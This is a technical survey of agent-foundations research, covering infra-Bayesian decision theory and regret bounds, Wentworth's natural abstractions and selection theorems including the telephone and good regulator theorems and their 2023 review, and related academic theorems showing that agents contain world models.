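Credal sets cause problems when the agent receives evidence. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives a reward of 1. If not, the agent guesses red or black and receives 1 for a correct guess.

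Before the draw, the best plan is to guess black. The agent then wins on black and yellow, which together have probability 2/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow. If it plans to guess red, it wins on red and yellow, but there may be no yellow balls, so its worst-case probability of winning is 1/3.

The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every distribution in its credal set by Bayes' rule. The chance of black now ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red from 1/3 to 1. The agent should now switch to red under the worst-case rule, even though its plan already allowed for what it has learned.

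Infra-Bayesianism repairs this by remembering what the excluded outcomes would have paid. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a version for finite problems. In place of a probability distribution they use an *a-measure* $(\lambda\mu, b)$, which consists of a distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda \ge 0$ and an offset $b \ge 0$. It values a payoff $f$ at

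$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

An *infradistribution* is, for these purposes, a set of a-measures, and the agent again takes the lowest value in the set. When the agent observes an event $L$, it restricts each measure to $L$ and moves the value of everything outside $L$ into the offset:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big),$$

where $L$ is 1 on the observed event and 0 elsewhere, and $g$ is the payoff under the agent's plan. It then rescales the set, if necessary, so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1.

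In the urn, let $p$ be the probability of black. After "not yellow", each a-measure has weight 1/3 on red, weight $p$ on black, and an offset of $2/3 - p$, which is what yellow would have contributed. Guessing red is worth $1/3 + 2/3 - p = 1 - p$, which is 1/3 at worst. Guessing black is worth $p + 2/3 - p = 2/3$, so the agent keeps to its plan. A plain credal set cannot store the offset, so the program needs the more general object.

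### Predictors and physical worlds

Kosoy and Appel first applied infra-Bayesianism to environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box if it predicts the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. A second, transparent box contains a thousand dollars, and the agent may take both boxes.

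In the infra-Bayesian treatment of Newcomb's problem, the prediction is completely unknown, and an imaginary outcome with the highest possible reward, *Nirvana*, occurs whenever the agent does something other than what the predictor expected. An incorrect prediction is therefore never the worst case. The worst case is a million dollars if the agent takes one box and a thousand if it takes both, so an agent that chooses the action with the best worst case takes one box.

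Appel later judged the early post on this subject to have too many special conditions, and rebuilt it. A hypothesis can describe the world from outside or from the agent's point of view, and can cover the whole of history at once or go step by step. Appel gave conditions under which the four resulting kinds of description translate into one another, and found that Nirvana appears automatically in the most obvious translation from the outside view to the agent's view. These translation theorems are internal to infra-Bayesianism and use its earlier definitions of infradistributions and updating.

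Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy introduced in 2021, also begins with the outside view. Its hypotheses relate the state of the physical world to a table of every program's output. Kosoy's *bridge transform* takes such a hypothesis and determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, we change a program's output in the table, leave the physical world as it was, and check whether the hypothesis allows the combination. If it doesn't, the world must be running the program.

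Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp. Take the hypothesis that the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, with the output left open. Under this hypothesis, we can't change the output without changing the lamp, so the lamp must be running the program. If the hypothesis instead leaves the output and the lamp open and unconnected, we can change the output freely, and nothing needs to be running the program.

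When asked, Kosoy said that ordinary probability couldn't do the same job. If an agent is certain that the output is 1, its hypothesis excludes every combination in which the output is 0, whether or not the lamp has anything to do with the program, so the test for whether the program is running is always positive. In her example, an agent that already knows the answer to $2+2$ will always conclude that the universe is computing it. She also says that an agent with a single distribution over its own future behavior would find that most other policies lead to Nirvana, so it couldn't compare its options. Physicalism therefore depends on the research program's central definition, and replacing infradistributions with probability distributions would break it.

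In the first version of physicalism, the test can show that a program must be running, but never that it isn't. The agent evaluates by the worst case, so if it disliked some computation, such as a simulation of someone in pain, it would assume that the computation was running whatever it did, and the dislike could never affect its choices. The theory therefore required *monotonicity*, meaning that a larger set of running programs never counts as worse. A later revision changed physicalism's definitions to remove this requirement. Neither the objection nor the fix came from the other research programs.

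### Infra-Bayesian logic

Infradistributions can also serve as logical statements. One credal set implies another if the second contains the first. For example, "the chance of heads is 0.5" implies "the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6". The conjunction of two credal sets is their intersection, and their disjunction is the smallest convex set that contains both.

Convexity makes this logic differ from ordinary logic. In ordinary logic, the belief that the chance of heads is 0.5 contradicts the belief that it is either 0.2 or 0.8. Here the two are compatible, because the smallest convex set containing 0.2 and 0.8 is the whole interval between them, which includes 0.5.

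Kosoy used this order on beliefs to connect the program to modal UDT, an earlier decision theory from the circle around MIRI. A modal UDT agent looks for proofs that an action leads to a certain payoff, and takes the action with the best payoff it can prove. Kosoy adds a perfect predictor to an ordinary decision problem, with Nirvana for wrong predictions. She claims that worst-case choice then selects the action $a$ for which "the predictor expects $a$", combined with the agent's beliefs, implies the highest guaranteed reward. If we read "implies" as "proves", this is modal UDT's rule. When she posted the claim, she had checked it only for credal sets. The claim is close to a translation theorem, though modal UDT isn't one of the programs compared here.

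### Regret bounds

None of this shows that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn. Much of the program's recent work consists of theorems about *regret*, which measures how far a learner falls short of a benchmark over $T$ rounds. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

They mostly concern *bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to every arm $x$. In each round an adversary, often called nature, picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's credal set for the chosen arm, in any way it likes. Regret is

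$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big], \qquad V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)],$$

where $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, $y_t$ is the outcome in round $t$ and $r$ is the reward.

With the coin and the sure 0.45 as the two arms, $V^*$ is 0.45, so a learner that always takes the sure payment has no regret, even if the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several hypotheses can be true at once, which can make the standard more demanding. If the learner also considers the hypothesis that the chance of heads is at least 0.55, and the chance is always 0.6, that hypothesis is true too, and low regret against it requires an average payoff of nearly 0.55. The learner therefore has to exploit a helpful environment, but only to the extent that one of its hypotheses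 describes the help.

In the master's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved that regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds is possible when linear equations connect arms, hypotheses and outcomes. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 in total, or 0.01 per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Kosoy suggested reinforcement learning as a next step.

Appel and Kosoy took that step with a borrowed tool, the *decision-estimation coefficient* of Dylan Foster and colleagues. It measures how much regret an agent risks among models that its data can't yet tell apart. In the ordinary theory each model predicts a single distribution, so two models are hard to distinguish when their distributions are close. With credal sets the relation is one-sided. If the data look like a fair coin, the hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.6" could have produced them, but a fair coin can't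 produce everything that hypothesis allows. Appel and Kosoy therefore define the distance from a set $\Psi$ to a set $\Phi$ as

$$D(\Psi \to \Phi) = \max_{\mu \in \Psi}\, \min_{\nu \in \Phi}\, D(\mu, \nu),$$

which is zero when $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. With this and two other changes they recover an upper bound like Foster's, along with a weaker lower bound.

For the bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the new bound grows linearly with the dimension of the hypothesis class, while the old one grew with its square. For robust reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, the new bound grows as $\sqrt{T}$ in the number of episodes $T$, an improvement on the $T^{2/3}$ in earlier work by Tian and colleagues. Neither result comes with an efficient algorithm.

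Kosoy and Pathak supply one for a special case of the thesis's setting, in which arms and outcomes each fill a ball. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid that approximates the average outcomes it treats as possible, prefers the arm with the best worst case, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the observed averages fall too far outside it. Each enlargement at least doubles a determinant, so the number of enlargements grows only with $\log T$. The learner never discovers possibilities that nature doesn't use, but it doesn't need to. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of $T^{2/3}$ and credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with improving it to $\sqrt{T}$ from their notes.

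They also show that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list) rather than a ball, if the arms fill a general polytope, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In each of these cases, there is almost certainly no efficient algorithm for finding the best arm, even when the true hypothesis is already known.

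*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies the idea of incomplete hypotheses to prediction, using sets of labels instead of sets of distributions. Suppose the true hypothesis allows rain or snow tomorrow. The prediction "rain or snow" is correct if it rains or snows. The prediction "rain, snow or sun" is a mistake even if it rains, because the true hypothesis excludes sun. Kosoy proves that, for any class of hypotheses, the best possible number of mistakes over $N$ rounds is constant, proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, or $N$, up to logarithmic factors.

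*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* compares the two theories for general environments, the case that motivated the program, and adds examples that probe the limits of infra-Bayesian learning. The regret bounds above cover much narrower settings. Implementations are also at an early stage. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof of concept, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. They report that it has lower worst-case regret than classical agents under Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty that gives no grounds for choosing probabilities) and finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem.

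Their software relies on a result Appel published in 2020, that only the minimal points of an infradistribution affect its values. The software stores only the corners of the set of minimal points. In the urn example, two corners are enough, one with no black balls and one with no yellow. Updating maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners. Without Appel's result, they would need another way to represent an infinite set on a computer. Their work therefore depends on the result, though it comes from the same research program they are implementing.

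### What it takes from older fields

The basic object, the credal set, predates infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak credit the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi, the general theory of such sets to the statistician Peter Walley, and the derivation of worst-case choice from axioms about preferences to the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. In the journal version of the bandit thesis, also called *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) defines regret using the *lower prevision*, the standard term in that literature for a worst-case expectation. The definition of a robust bandit's hypotheses depends on this earlier work.

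Infra-Bayesianism adds the offsets, the updating rule that uses them, and the treatment of predictors. It may eventually supply a new argument for worst-case choice too. Kosoy has asked which rules for choosing under a credal set allow an agent to learn. She knows of worst-case choice, certain blends related to it, and rules that assume nature cooperates. If there are no others, an agent that has to learn from an uncooperative world would have little alternative to worst-case choice or something like it. Such a result would resemble a selection theorem, although Kosoy presents it as a contribution to the axiomatic tradition in decision theory.

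The program borrows results from learning theory, and its proofs depend on them. Appel and Kosoy build on Foster's coefficient and its accompanying algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak derive their running time from a theorem by Daniel Bienstock on quadratic optimisation, and their lower bound from an existing one for ordinary linear bandits.

### Links to Garrabrant's work and the other programs

The closest link to another alignment researcher's mathematics is the method Appel and Kosoy's paper uses to estimate the environment. Their algorithm imitates a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds fall outside what a true hypothesis allows, that hypothesis's bettor profits on average. No bettor can hold more than the total wealth, so the total error over $T$ rounds is bounded.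 For a finite class $H$ of hypotheses, the bound is $\ln(2|H|/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

One extra bettor profits when the odds overstate the rewards. This bettor is needed because odds can be too optimistic without contradicting a true hypothesis. For instance, if the hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm whose true reward is 0.8, odds that imply 0.9 are still consistent with it.

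Appel and Kosoy say that three earlier works inspired the market. One is a 2017 paper by Garrabrant, Critch and three others on *logical induction* (also called Garrabrant induction), which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among traders. When Kosoy announced the result, she called the connection between the two theories tight. But Appel and Kosoy define their own bettors and prove their own bounds, so deleting the citation wouldn't affect any proof. By the deletion test, the citation is a courtesy reference and Kosoy's remark is a comparison. Here the test doesn't capture an influence that Appel and Kosoy openly acknowledge. Logical induction predates both Cartesian frames and the boundaries program, so it doesn't link infra-Bayesianism to either.

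Kosoy's written remark on Cartesian frames comes from a note on *ambidistributions*, which describe how much power an agent has over a system. Suppose the agent picks from $X$, the environment picks from $Y$, and $F$ sends each pair of choices to an outcome. For any payoff $u$, Kosoy defines

$$F^\heartsuit(u) = \max_{\theta \in \Delta X}\, \min_{\eta \in \Delta Y}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \times \eta}[u \circ F],$$

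where $\Delta X$ is the set of probability distributions on $X$. This is the best average payoff the agent can guarantee. She observes that $F$ can be regarded as a Cartesian frame and that the connection seems a natural one to explore.

The two definitions agree in one case. Let $u$ be 1 on a set $T$ of outcomes and 0 elsewhere, and suppose the agent and the environment each have finitely many options. Then $F^\heartsuit(u) = 1$ exactly when some option of the agent leads into $T$ whatever the environment does, which is Garrabrant's definition of being able to ensure $T$. In his umbrella example, the value is 1 for "the agent has an umbrella" and 0 for "it rains". But Kosoy only makes a comparison in her note, without using any theorem about frames, and leaves the connection for later.

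In a post on four kinds of hypothesis, Appel noted that treating the environment as a second player resembles swapping the agent and environment in a Cartesian frame. Appel also warned that the post wouldn't give hypotheses the full treatment that frames would call for.

None of the infra-Bayesian results above use definitions or theorems from natural abstractions, selection theorems or boundaries. Kosoy and Pathak's 81 references include "Embedded Agency", which they cite for the importance of learning without realizability, but no work from any of the other programs. The papers they cite by Garrabrant and Critch are on other subjects. Kosoy knew of frames despite this omission, since she had already remarked on them elsewhere.

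In the other direction, Garrabrant's definitions and proofs for frames and factored sets don't use infra-Bayesian theorems. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets concerns the set of all distributions that make the factors independent. That set isn't convex, so it isn't a credal set, and the infra-Bayesian results about credal sets don't apply to it directly. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide between dealing card 0 and dealing card 3 mixes two distributions in which size and parity are independent, but in the mixture each determines the other. A safety proposal by David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, uses credal sets, but the idea of credal sets is Levi's, and using them doesn't by itself involve an infra-Bayesian theorem.

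## Natural abstractions and selection theorems, 2020 to 2025

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave most of the world unspecified, but the theory doesn't determine which parts are worth describing. John Wentworth's natural abstractions program addresses that question. He began in 2020 with the observation that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away.

Consider a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Someone choosing streets in Los Angeles can ignore nearly every turn the driver took in San Francisco and keep only a few facts, such as which highway the car took and when. Let $X$ be the details of one part of a system, and let $Y$ be a part far away. A summary $f(X)$ keeps everything relevant to $Y$ if

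$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

The smallest summary with this property is the prediction $P(Y \mid X)$. Two states of $X$ have the same summary exactly when they lead to the same predictions about $Y$. Wentworth calls this the Minimal Map Theorem, and it is closely related to textbook results on sufficient statistics. It is too general as an account of concepts, because a probability distribution over everything far away could be as complicated as the thing it summarises. Wentworth wanted to know what form these summaries take in practice.

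### The telephone theorem

He found a partial answer in the children's game where players whisper a message down a line. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) concerns a chain of variables $M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \cdots$ in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Suppose also that the mutual information between $M_0$ and $M_1$ is finite. Let $f_n(M_n) = P(M_0 \mid M_n)$, the best guess about the original message from the $n$th one. Then:

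- $f_n(M_n)$ keeps all the information that $M_n$ has about $M_0$.
- As $n$ grows, $f_n(M_n)$ and $f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$ become arbitrarily close, with probability approaching 1.

The first part follows from the definition of $f_n$. The proof of the second has four steps:

1. $I(M_0; M_n)$ can never increase along the chain and can never fall below zero, so it approaches a limit.
2. Far enough along, each step therefore loses almost no information. In a chain like this, the loss equals $I(M_0; M_n \mid M_{n+1})$.
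3. If that quantity is nearly zero, $M_{n+1}$ nearly screens off $M_n$ from $M_0$. $M_n$ also screens off $M_{n+1}$ from $M_0$, by the definition of the chain.
4. Learning both messages is then hardly better than learning either one alone, so the two guesses about $M_0$ must nearly agree.

Suppose the message is two fair bits. Every player passes on the first bit perfectly but flips the second one time in ten. The information that survives is:

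| Steps | Bits of information about the original |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.008 |

In the long run, the guess about the second bit approaches fifty-fifty, so the guess about the whole message depends only on the first bit, which each player copies exactly. Wentworth calls such a quantity a *deterministic constraint*.

His physical example is a sealed box of gas, with its microscopic state at successive moments as the messages. Collisions amplify tiny uncertainties until almost everything about the individual molecules is unpredictable. Energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box don't change, so they can carry information over long periods. These are also, up to a change of variables, the quantities people use to describe a gas. The messages can also be layers in space. A toaster's heat reaches a distant thermometer through successive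 layers of air, and each layer is a Markov blanket around the ones inside it.

The constraint need not be exact at any stage. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match an original string, then cuts two to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of about 1 mm at every cut. No string exactly matches its parent, but the number of strings doubles at each stage, so the error in their average grows more and more slowly. Its variance is 0.5 mm² after one stage, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and it never exceeds 1. The average of the last generation is therefore about as good as a single measurement of the original string, however many generations there are.

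The telephone theorem requires somebody to choose the chain. In 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition of abstraction based on *redundant* information, which doesn't require that choice. We take a set of variables, pick one at random, and replace its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given all the others. We repeat this many times and ask what we can still learn about the original values. If $X^0$ is the starting state and $X^\infty$ is the state after indefinitely many rounds, the amount of redundant information is $I(X^0; X^\infty)$.

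For example, suppose each of three devices has a dial and a light. The dials all show the same fair bit, and each light is on or off at random. If we redraw one device given the other two, its dial must match theirs, but its light comes out at random. Eventually only the shared bit remains, so the devices have one bit of redundant information. Wentworth uses the example of a gear. We can work out how fast the whole gear is turning from any small patch of metal, but the rattling of one atom gives us no information about atoms on the other side.

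### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth names the three parts of an agent's type signature: its *representation* (the components), its *interfaces* (their inputs and outputs) and its *embedding* (how the components correspond to the physical system). A selection theorem usually assumes some of these and derives the others.

*Some existing selection theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) applies this scheme to older results. One is the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. Suppose gamblers repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Betting everything on heads each round gives the highest expected wealth, but a single tail wipes the gambler out, so only 0.6% of those who try it survive ten rounds. Gamblers who bet a fifth of their wealth on heads each time grow about 2% richer per round in the long run, which is the fastest possible rate. They behave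 as though maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth. The representation is a probability distribution, the interfaces are bets and their results, and the embedding assumes that the gambler affects the world only by betting. Wentworth likes this example because it shows that agents who act as if they value log wealth end up with the money, without giving a reason why anyone *should* value it.

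His main contribution to world models is a reworked theorem from cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates. According to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024), their paper has been cited more than 1,700 times but never clearly states what it proves.

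*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker than the claim that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $R$ the regulator's response and $Z$ the outcome, which $S$ and $R$ determine. The regulator tries to make $Z$ as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby showed that if an optimal regulator gives two different responses to the same state, both must lead to the same outcome. We can then drop the pointless variation, which makes $R$ a function of $S$. They call any such function a model, but by that definition a regulator that copied its input would also be a model. Their proof also assumes that the regulator sees $S$ directly.

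Wentworth first lets the regulator see only some evidence $X$ about the system. The simplest optimal response then depends on $X$ only through the posterior $P(S \mid X)$. The regulator therefore behaves like one that calculates probabilities, though it may not actually calculate any.

To get a model inside the regulator, he adds a memory. The regulator sees $X$, stores some of it as $M$, and later receives a second piece of information $Y$, which determines the decision it faces. It must then respond using only $M$ and $Y$. He imposes four conditions:

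- The regulator maximises expected utility.
- The information arrives in two rounds.
- Storage is costly, so $M$ contains as little information as possible.
- The possible decisions are varied enough that, whenever two pieces of evidence lead to different posteriors, at least one decision has a different best answer under each.

Under these conditions, two observations leave the same memory exactly when they lead to the same posterior:

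$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x').$$

Suppose someone reads a barometer in the morning and leaves a note for a colleague, who will make a decision in the afternoon. A low reading means a 90% chance of rain, a falling or unsteady reading means 60%, and a high reading means 10%. If the colleague only ever decides whether to take an umbrella, which is worth doing above 50%, the note needs just two possible messages. If the colleague might also have to decide whether to cancel a picnic, which is worth doing only above 75%, the note must also distinguish 90% from 60%, so it needs three messages, one for each posterior probability. A fourth message would not help with any decision about rain, because falling and unsteady readings give the same probability.

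The fourth condition excludes many simple organisms. Wentworth told AXRP that the bacterium *E. coli* uses the number of phosphate groups attached to a molecule on its surface to track whether sugar is becoming more concentrated. It then either keeps swimming or tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Because *E. coli* makes only that one choice, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to have a full probability distribution over where the sugar is.

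Wentworth hoped for similar theorems about goals. Coherence theorems define utility over the outcomes of bets specified in advance. To him, human goals seem to be about latent variables, which people infer using their own models of the world rather than observe. He conjectured that the type signature of markets, which have no single utility function, is a committee of expected-utility maximisers, but he had proved only the version without probabilities. He expected the core ideas to eventually unite in a few fundamental theorems of agency, or perhaps just one.

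One of Wentworth's own examples builds on Garrabrant's work. Garrabrant, Critch and others defined logical inductors and built one as a market, and Wentworth later showed that every logical inductor behaves like a market. His theorem depends on their definition. But, as with Appel and Kosoy's betting algorithm, the earlier work it uses predates Cartesian frames, so it doesn't connect selection theorems to frames or factored sets.

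The comments on *Selection Theorems* show a looser connection to other work. Evan Hubinger pointed Wentworth to *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, which Hubinger had co-written, and said it contained no selection theorems but did classify possible types of goal. Wentworth replied that it explained type signatures much better than his own sketch. None of Wentworth's theorems depends on that paper. Linda Linsefors offered a paper, written with Caspar Oesterheld and two others, about what bandit algorithms learn in situations like Newcomb's problem. Wentworth agreed that it was a selection theorem, though it had been written without his framework.

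### How the two projects were meant to fit together

The reworked regulator theorem takes $S$ as given. A regulator that meets its conditions must remember a probability distribution over $S$, but $S$ could be the positions of molecules or the arrangement of the furniture. Natural abstractions were meant to settle which variables to use by identifying those that matter to any mind in the same world. A selection theorem would then explain why successful minds come to use them. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that this claim about successful minds would be trivial if he defined abstraction in terms of how minds work.

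None of his theorems from this period establishes that link. The closest they come is sharing a lemma. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* uses the Minimal Map Theorem to show that the smallest adequate memory is a posterior distribution, and *The Telephone Theorem* uses a lemma from that theorem to show that the posterior carries all the conserved information. Both proofs need the lemma or a replacement for it, but it is close enough to textbook statistics that any of the other programs could have used it too.

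We can connect the two setups in a limited way by letting $S$ be everything far away from $X$. A regulator that meets the four conditions must then store exactly $P(S \mid X)$, which is the minimal summary in Wentworth's account of abstraction. Two such regulators would store the same summary even if they had different goals, as long as each faced a varied enough set of decisions. This conclusion isn't in the post on regulators, which doesn't mention abstraction. It is also weak, because it covers only optimal agents with no wasted memory and allows them to encode the summary in any way, including ways that nobody else could read.

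Modularity looked like another way to connect the projects. Organisms and trained neural networks both tend to be modular, meaning that their parts interact more internally than with one another. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that a mind might have one module for each abstraction. Wentworth thought researchers still lacked the right definition of a module, and that a theorem about the wrong definition would have to assume a lot and prove little. *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (Wentworth, 2021) discusses the kinds of result he was hoping for. Wentworth argued that modules allow smoother changes, but Charlie Steiner objected in a comment on the post that this may have the biology backwards. Steiner thinks body plans are modular because this lets a small mutation make a large but survivable change, such as an extra body segment.

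### The 2023 review

In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the natural abstractions program after discussing a draft with Wentworth. They separated the claim that many minds learn the same abstractions from the claim that those abstractions are functions of redundant information. They also checked the program's proofs.

Wentworth's proof of the telephone theorem assumed, for simplicity, that the information stops falling at some finite step, although in most chains it only approaches its limit. Before the review, Lang had stated the exact case for finite variables in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*: $M_1$ and $M_2$ carry the same amount of information about $M_0$ if and only if $P(M_0 \mid m_1) = P(M_0 \mid m_2)$ for every pair of values that can occur together. The review proves the general case for discrete variables and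 for continuous variables with a density.

It also proves Wentworth's generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. The original theorem concerns independent samples from a distribution with unknown parameters. If a fixed number of summary figures captures everything the samples reveal about the parameters, no matter how many samples there are, then under some regularity conditions the distribution belongs to the exponential family, which includes the normal and Poisson distributions. Wentworth extended this to variables that each interact with only a few neighbors. Let $\Theta$ be the parameters, and let $\psi_i$ be the factor that describes how the variables in group $N_i$ interact. If a few numbers summarise everything $X$ reveals about $\Theta$, then

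$$P(X \mid \Theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\Theta)}\, \exp\Big(U(\Theta)^{\top} \sum_{i \notin E} g_i(X_{N_i})\Big)\, h(X) \prod_{i \in E} \psi_i(X_{N_i} \mid \Theta),$$

where $E$ is a small set of exceptions and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Outside $E$, the parameters affect the variables only through a single sum. Wentworth had hoped this would give a convenient form for the behavior of a system's parts once we know its abstractions.

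The results were in quite different states by the end of the review:

| Result | Before the review | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone theorem | Detailed sketch | Full proof |
| Generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem | Detailed sketch for one kind of network | Proof for two kinds, with some technical conditions left to clarify |
| Telephone summaries are functions of redundant information | Sketch | Still a sketch |
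| Redundant information leads to exponential-family distributions | Wentworth had announced a proof | Wentworth said the proof was wrong and put 80% on the claim being false |

One of the main objections, none of which concerned gaps in proofs, was that the telephone theorem places no limit on the size of the summary. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem still holds, and the summary is the entire message. Yet Wentworth had cited the theorem to support the claim that distant parts of a system interact through *low-dimensional* summaries. He conceded that he had been overexcited. He had assumed, from his intuitions about physics, that there would be few deterministic constraints, and he now thought this might not be true in general. This objection produced the clearest retraction of any. It fits the definition of a correction, except that the reviewers were assessing the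 program from outside rather than defending a rival one.

They also objected that information theory ignores how a mind encodes what it knows. Some functions are easy to compute and practically impossible to invert. If one mind stores $X$ and another stores a scrambled version of $X$, they have the same information, but neither can use the other's. The hypothesis was supposed to help people understand an AI's concepts, which requires the concepts to be translatable. Wentworth agreed entirely and said he had mainly been working on this for the past month.

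One objection was that redundancy depends on which variables we use to describe a system. Suppose two particles have normally distributed positions with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. Each position gives about 1.2 bits of information about the other. If we instead describe the particles by their center of mass and the distance between them, the two numbers are independent and the redundancy is gone. Wentworth answered that physical interactions are local, which strongly favors variables that describe small neighborhoods. A quantum physicist commented that his field has the same problem and solves it the same way. But one reviewer pointed out that physicists often do use the center of mass, so Wentworth must have a narrower idea of a reasonable description than physicists do.

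Garrabrant had raised a similar concern about Pearl's method two years earlier, and had designed factored sets to avoid starting from a given list of variables. Neither the reviewers' objection nor Wentworth's answer uses Garrabrant's definitions. The question came up again in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), which grew out of a conversation at an agent foundations fellowship and covers much the same ground as an earlier post claiming that natural abstractions depend on the observer.

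The reviewers were also dissatisfied with the use of limits at infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory that kept only the information that survives at infinity would discard it. Wentworth agreed and admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

The reviewers were most worried about the lack of experiments, since Wentworth had begun the theory in order to test the hypothesis. He had tried a few. An attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life basically failed, while a search for local ones in an image-generating network went quite well, but he hadn't written up either. The reviewers suggested training a program on handwritten digits to find the least information that makes the pixels independent of one another, then checking whether it corresponds to the digit and the style of handwriting.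 Wentworth liked the idea, but he was trying to find the right definitions quickly and thought that formalising the wrong ones would mostly make the work easier to defend.

### Whether later work used the repairs

The repaired proofs seem to have had little influence on later work. Wentworth went on to focus on natural latents, whose definition doesn't involve a chain or a limit and so doesn't depend on either version of the telephone theorem. The generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem lost most of its purpose when the proposed link to redundancy failed. The reviewers had advised people to work on finite systems and on encoding rather than refine the existing results.

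The objections may have mattered more. Natural latents come with error bounds for finite systems, as the reviewers had wanted, but Wentworth said in his reply that he had already been working on finite systems for a couple of months, so the timing doesn't show that the review caused the change. One of the reviewers later wrote that the review had been less useful because people discussed natural abstractions much less than before. Lang stayed involved, and Shallow Review lists him with Garrabrant and Eisenstat on the paper about factored space models.

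Other researchers have worked directly on the regulator theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) starts from the intermediate version that Wentworth called "a little less silly" and removes the assumption that the system's state and the regulator's response fully determine the outcome. The paper builds on his work, but within the selection theorems program. Researchers in artificial life have also cited his post for the point that Conant and Ashby didn't prove what their title claims.

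### Academic theorems of the same form

Two results by academic machine-learning researchers may best fit Wentworth's description of a selection theorem. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must know if it can adapt to changes in its environment. Their agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and its utility depends on the decision and on other variables in a causal graph. They assume that the decision doesn't affect those other variables and that no single decision is best in every environment. The agent must also do well under a large class of *shifts*, which are interventions that change how one or more variables behave.

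They conclude that, for almost all such environments, the agent's optimal policies under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences its utility. The policies of a nearly optimal agent determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the agent's regret when that regret is small. This holds regardless of the agent's training or architecture.

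For example, suppose an agent bets on whether it is raining and whether the sidewalk is wet. Ordinarily, each is evidence of the other. But if somebody soaks the sidewalk with a hose, an agent that adapts well won't take the wet sidewalk as evidence of rain. If somebody made it rain, the agent would change its bet on the sidewalk. Anyone who watches the agent's bets under both interventions can work out that rain causes wet sidewalks and not the reverse. They can also work out the probabilities by mixing interventions in different proportions and finding the point where the agent changes its bet.

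*General agents contain world models* (2025) replaces changes in the environment with variety in the agent's goals. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and each can be reached from any other. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent must succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in one state leads to another. The estimate is more accurate when the goals are longer and the agent is closer to optimal.

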